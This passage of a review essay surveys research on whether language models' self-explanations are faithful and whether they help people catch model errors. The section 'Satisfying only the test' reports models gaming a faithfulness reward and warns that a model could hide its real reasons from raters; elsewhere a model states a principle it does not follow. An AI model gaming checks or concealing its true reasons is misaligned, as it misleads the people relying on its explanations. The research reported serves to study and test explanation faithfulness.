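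People have been slow to apply these distinctions when they use a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that a central claim depends on the chain-of-thought being a true account of the model's computation in 21.7% of the papers, and in 14 of 35 medical papers.

### Predicting what the model will do next

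Better models are misled by fewer planted cues, which is a further problem for tests that rely on them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) argues that these tests therefore reveal less and less about the newest models, and it measures simulatability instead.

The study covers 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions based mostly on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave. For each question, the researchers found another record that differed in at most two features. An observer saw the first record and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer for the second record, once with the model's explanation and once without it. The observers were five other language models, which made it possible to test 7,000 pairs of records.

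The score compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations reduced the observers' mistakes by about a third, after counting the new mistakes that explanations caused.

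The explanation misled all five observers in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to the clear and plausible principle it had stated.

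The gain also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas, which is discouraging for anyone who wants explanations of contested decisions. When observers were predicting the model's guesses about people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common after changes to education or occupation, but not after changes to sex, race or age. The explanations therefore seemed less reliable about how the models used the most relevant facts, and there was little sign that they concealed a bias.

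### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation might help an observer because it is sensible, even if the model that wrote it had no access to its own reasons. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
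|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *A Positive Case* concludes that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The advantage also appears for Gemma 3, which has no separate reasoning text to consult. But it is small, since explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the 11.0% to 36.5% therefore comes from models' tendency to decide similar cases in similar ways and their ability to describe that way well. This is useful to an observer, but it is weak evidence that a model is reporting on itself. It would also help least when a model's reason was peculiar to it, such as a bias learned from one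 hospital's records.

A position paper from July 2026 is much more sceptical. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call models' explanations of themselves highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. They also argue that the existing tests don't suit such explanations, for three reasons:

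- A model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a change in the answer may have nothing to do with the change in the input.
- Tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can alter the answer. By the rule of the insertion test, a faithful explanation would then have to mention the comma.
- Deleting or inserting words can produce unnatural text, and a model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows.

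The second and third points are serious for tests that insert random words, but they matter less for the February study, which used real records instead of damaged text. That study also partly addressed the first point. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated how well an observer could do if they always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78% and the actual gain was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

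Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability in detail because they regard it as rooted in plausibility and faithfulness. The comparison between families partly supports this view, since plausible explanations by other models did nearly as well as a model's own. But it also counts against their strongest claim, that models have no access to their own decision process. If that were true, a model's own explanations shouldn't do better than those of other models, but they did in all five families.

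They recommend judging explanations by whether people can act on them, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so their proposal still depends on testing faithfulness. Their objections are better read as advice on how to test. Someone checking the hospital's model should run each version of an application several times, compare the effects of meaningful and trivial changes, and keep every version realistic.

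Even a perfect test of this kind would give only an average. A gain of 35% does not show whether the nurse's explanation is one of the misleading ones. To find out, the hospital would have to test the model on her own application with the facts changed.

### Training against the tests

Developers could also train a model to score well on a faithfulness test instead of training it on human explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on two 8-billion-weight models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026).

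The inserted text was either random words or a statement of opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favoured a wrong answer. A program checked whether each insertion had changed the model's answer, and then had the model write 16 explanations. An explanation earned 1 point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. No person wrote or judged an explanation. In the training data, half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would average half a point.

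The table gives Phi-CCT scores for the original and trained models. The familiar datasets are e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about people's behaviour. Training used other examples from these two datasets and none from the new datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Model and insertions | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
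| Qwen3, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains were large on familiar datasets. On new ones, training with opinions still helped, especially for Qwen3, but training with random words had almost no effect. This might be because a model could do well on opinions by mentioning the teacher's opinion whenever its own answer matches it. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the teacher, the teacher probably influenced it. Anyone could follow this rule by reading the question and answer, without knowing anything about the model. The question and answer offer no such clue about the influence of random words.

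Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. The best score was 0.18, for Llama 3.1. According to the paper's text, this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the results table lists the reverse.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this on familiar data, but their explanations still didn't mention the insertion's influence.

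### Satisfying only the test

The scores may overstate the improvement in the explanations. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential using the original model, and didn't update this as training changed the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match those original results. They found no increase in copying the question, the most obvious form of cheating. But the explanations did get shorter, particularly when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations can more easily avoid mentioning an insertion that had no influence, but they tell the reader less.

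In one of their examples, the question says that Remy was in a hurry and "cut to the chase" when giving directions, and asks what Remy will want to do next. The model originally chose "give directions in an organized fashion", but after the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it chose the option about making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model explained that Remy would carry on without worrying whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation got full marks because it contains "tutorially", even though it contradicts the answer and doesn't say that the word made any difference.

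*Verbosity Tradeoffs* had warned of this before anyone tried it. A model trained on the insertion test might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. Worse, if people also rate its explanations, it might learn to explain itself faithfully except when the raters would disapprove of its real reasons. The hospital's model would then disclose that it used licence dates but not that it used the women's association.

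A model can also improve its record on planted cues by ignoring them instead of admitting that it used them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures the two separately, using arithmetic problems that include a professor's guess, which is right 75% of the time. It records how often the model's reasoning mentions the guess and how often the model follows a wrong one. The nurse would be better off with a model that ignored her association than with one that penalised her for it and said so.

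Since 2025, several teams have tried training models to report on their internal workings more directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, from late 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe, for example, what a feature inside the network represents or which input words influenced the output, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. The models could answer some familiar kinds of question about new cases, and they generally learned to explain themselves better than they learned to explain other models. This fits the small advantage that *A Positive Case* found. That study also suggests that the skill might carry over to ordinary explanations. But the training answers are only as good as the experiments that produced them, and Doi and colleagues' method of training on attribution scores has the same weakness.

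A developer who trains a model on one test can save a different test for evaluation. For example, if the hospital's supplier had rewarded the model for mentioning inserted words, the hospital could use pairs of real applications that differ in one fact to check whether the explanations predict which of them the model accepts. The supplier shouldn't know in advance which facts the hospital will change.

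## Testing whether the explanation helps its reader

Suppose a recruiter has to approve the model's rejection of the nurse, and the model has misread her licence date. An explanation given for accountability should make the recruiter more likely to notice the mistake. Even a faithful explanation can fail at this, such as when the date is hard to find in a page of reasoning. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing people a model's answers with and without explanations and recording what people decide.

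### How to score the test

The test must include some wrong answers from the model, because if the model is always right, people can get a perfect score just by agreeing with it. The comparison group should see the model's answers without explanations, so that any difference comes from the explanations. Researchers need to calculate people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, because the average can hide a difference between the two.

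Here is an invented example. Recruiters review 100 of a model's decisions, of which 80 are right.

| Recruiters' correct judgements | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's 80 right decisions | 60 | 72 |
| On its 20 wrong decisions | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 78 |

Average accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but the recruiters catch six errors instead of ten. The explanations have made them agree with the model more often, which improves the average because the model is usually right. A recruiter who accepted every answer from the model would score 80% and catch no errors. Accepting a model's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

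If the model is right in a share p of cases, and explanations raise people's accuracy by a on those cases and lower it by b on the rest, then

change in average accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b.

In the example, this is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. With the same a and b, the result would be a gain of 13 points for a model that was right 95% of the time and a loss of 2.5 points for one that was right half the time. So as models improve, the average reflects less of whether people catch the remaining errors.

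### When people and the model are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from the model and its explanations. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so letting it decide would have worked better.

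Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task and earned more for correct answers. The comparison group saw the model's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlights chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and those for the law school questions were short written arguments adapted from a textbook.

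On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. In all three tasks, no type of explanation did significantly better than showing only the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

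On book reviews, however, highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to trust the model less. Few people seem to have used explanations to look for errors. In a sample of participants' accounts, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning.

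### Written explanations from language models

Three later experiments tested explanations written by language models:

- Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, such as whether only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.
- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong.
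- Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished school but probably couldn't solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had got half of them wrong.

The table shows people's accuracy with no explanation and with one that argued for the model's answer.

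| Study | Model right, no explanation | Model right, explanation | Model wrong, no explanation | Model wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 61% | 87% | 49% | 35% |
| Kim and colleagues | 67% | 78% | 22% | 17% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% | 74% | 46% | 42% |

All three experiments show the pattern in the invented example. Average accuracy rose from 59% to 74% in Si and colleagues' experiment, and from 44.5% to 47.7% in Kim and colleagues', while people caught fewer of the model's errors. Si and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the effect of the explanations, because their comparison group saw only the claims, not ChatGPT's verdicts. The other two experiments don't have this problem, and their effects on wrong answers are smaller.

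Many readers also assume that these explanations describe how the model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took at least some of its responses that way. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this assumption.

Arguments can change people's minds even about everyday matters they already understand. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 commonsense questions from two sets, one about social situations and the other about general knowledge. Each question had its correct answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o argued for and against both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were with these arguments, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

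| What people saw | Social: correct answer | Social: wrong answer | General: correct answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is true. On the social questions, the plausibility gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. Showing both arguments didn't restore the gap on either set of questions.

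### Explanations that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that these results are disappointing because an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them verify the answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. A one-paragraph explanation that the nurse lacks relevant experience is quick to read, but checking it means reading her whole application.

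In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the route to it highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Another 170 people saw the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route, presumably because the directions were so hard to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying 50 cents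 instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance, so the recruiter's incentives may matter as well as the explanation.

This is good evidence that the effort needed to check an explanation matters, but the researchers designed the routes so that every error was visible. A bad reason for rejecting an applicant may be harder to spot than a route that crosses a wall.

In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) tested whether marking up a passage helps people check a model's answer. Participants saw a passage, a question about it and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. One group saw the plain passage, and another saw it with the evidence for the answer highlighted. A third group saw the highlights and notes explaining who or what the text referred to, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".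 Each group gave 18 ratings for each of 470 questions, and half of the answers were wrong.

People took a median of 322 seconds to complete a task of up to five questions with the plain passage. Highlights saved about 21 seconds, and highlights with notes saved 36, or about seven seconds per question. Both formats also improved accuracy, raising the log-odds of a correct judgement by 0.24 for highlights alone and 0.16 for highlights with notes. Someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 79% of the time with highlights alone and 78% with notes. Adding notes to the highlights made no significant difference to speed or accuracy.

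Eisenstein and colleagues don't report separate effects for right and wrong answers. But half the answers were wrong, so people couldn't have become more accurate by agreeing more often with right and wrong answers by the same amount. Highlights may have worked better here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because a reader can check who revived Eshmun from a sentence or two, while judging a mixed beer review requires weighing the whole review.

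### Sources, contradictions and opposing arguments

Other formats improved accuracy on wrong answers without reducing it on right ones. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no explanation.

| What people saw | Study | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues | +6 | +10 |
| Links and an explanation | Kim and colleagues | +13 | +1 |
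| Wikipedia passages | Si and colleagues | +18 | +5 |
| Passages and an explanation | Si and colleagues | +26 | −6 |
| Arguments for and against | Si and colleagues | +12 | +7 |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | +7 | +7 |
| The model's full reasoning | Palod and colleagues | +15 | 0 |

When the model was wrong, sources helped most if participants saw no explanation. Kim and colleagues' sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always the case. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had sources but opened none. Checking sources also takes longer than reading an explanation. Si and colleagues' participants spent 2.5 minutes on each claim when given Wikipedia passages and one minute when given ChatGPT's explanation.

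Seeing both sides made people more cautious, even when the model was right. In those cases, accuracy in Si and colleagues' experiment was 73%, compared with 87% for a one-sided explanation. Given how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy works out at about 69%, compared with 74% for one-sided explanations. A hospital might accept this lower accuracy if wrongly rejecting a nurse is worse than reviewing a few extra applications. Palod and colleagues' result is less certain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the improvement was about seven answers.

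Palod and colleagues describe the model's full reasoning as persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favourable, because people shown the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones.

Contradictions in an explanation can also help readers recognize that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. Those three questions may have been easier in other ways, but Si and colleagues' participants also mentioned contradictions most often when asked how they had recognized a wrong explanation. Contradictions will be less useful as a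 clue if newer models produce fewer of them.

An explanation can also show similar cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and others in which people classified census records and short biographies with a model's help. Similar examples improved their overall performance on both tasks, while highlights did not. A recruiter could use such examples to see how the hospital had treated applicants like the nurse. If those decisions were biased, though, the comparison would make the decision about her look normal.

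### The formats people prefer

Asking readers which explanation they like best is a poor substitute for these tests. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet this was the most popular format. It led by 13 votes to 11, so the difference in accuracy is more informative than the vote, although not every format had planted errors in all three types of problem.

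*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. Its 80 participants each checked four mathematics solutions, two of which were wrong. They rated a more structured explanation as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary version. The difference wasn't significant. The structured explanations were much longer, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow, and one wanted a tool to check each step and flag possible errors.

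### Noticing an unfair decision

The answers in all these experiments were right or wrong, but a decision can also be unfair. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested fairness explanations on people making parole decisions with an AI's help. The explanations improved decisions slightly, but didn't significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI. The results also suggest that people moved towards whichever definition of fairness the explanation used, so a hospital that chose the definition would influence what its recruiters considered fair.

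The nurse can check some explanations more easily than a recruiter can. She knows when her licence expires, so if the explanation gives the date the model used, she can spot a mistake in seconds. But if the model penalised her for the women's association and the explanation cites the gap in her employment instead, checking won't reveal this, because the dates of the gap match her CV.
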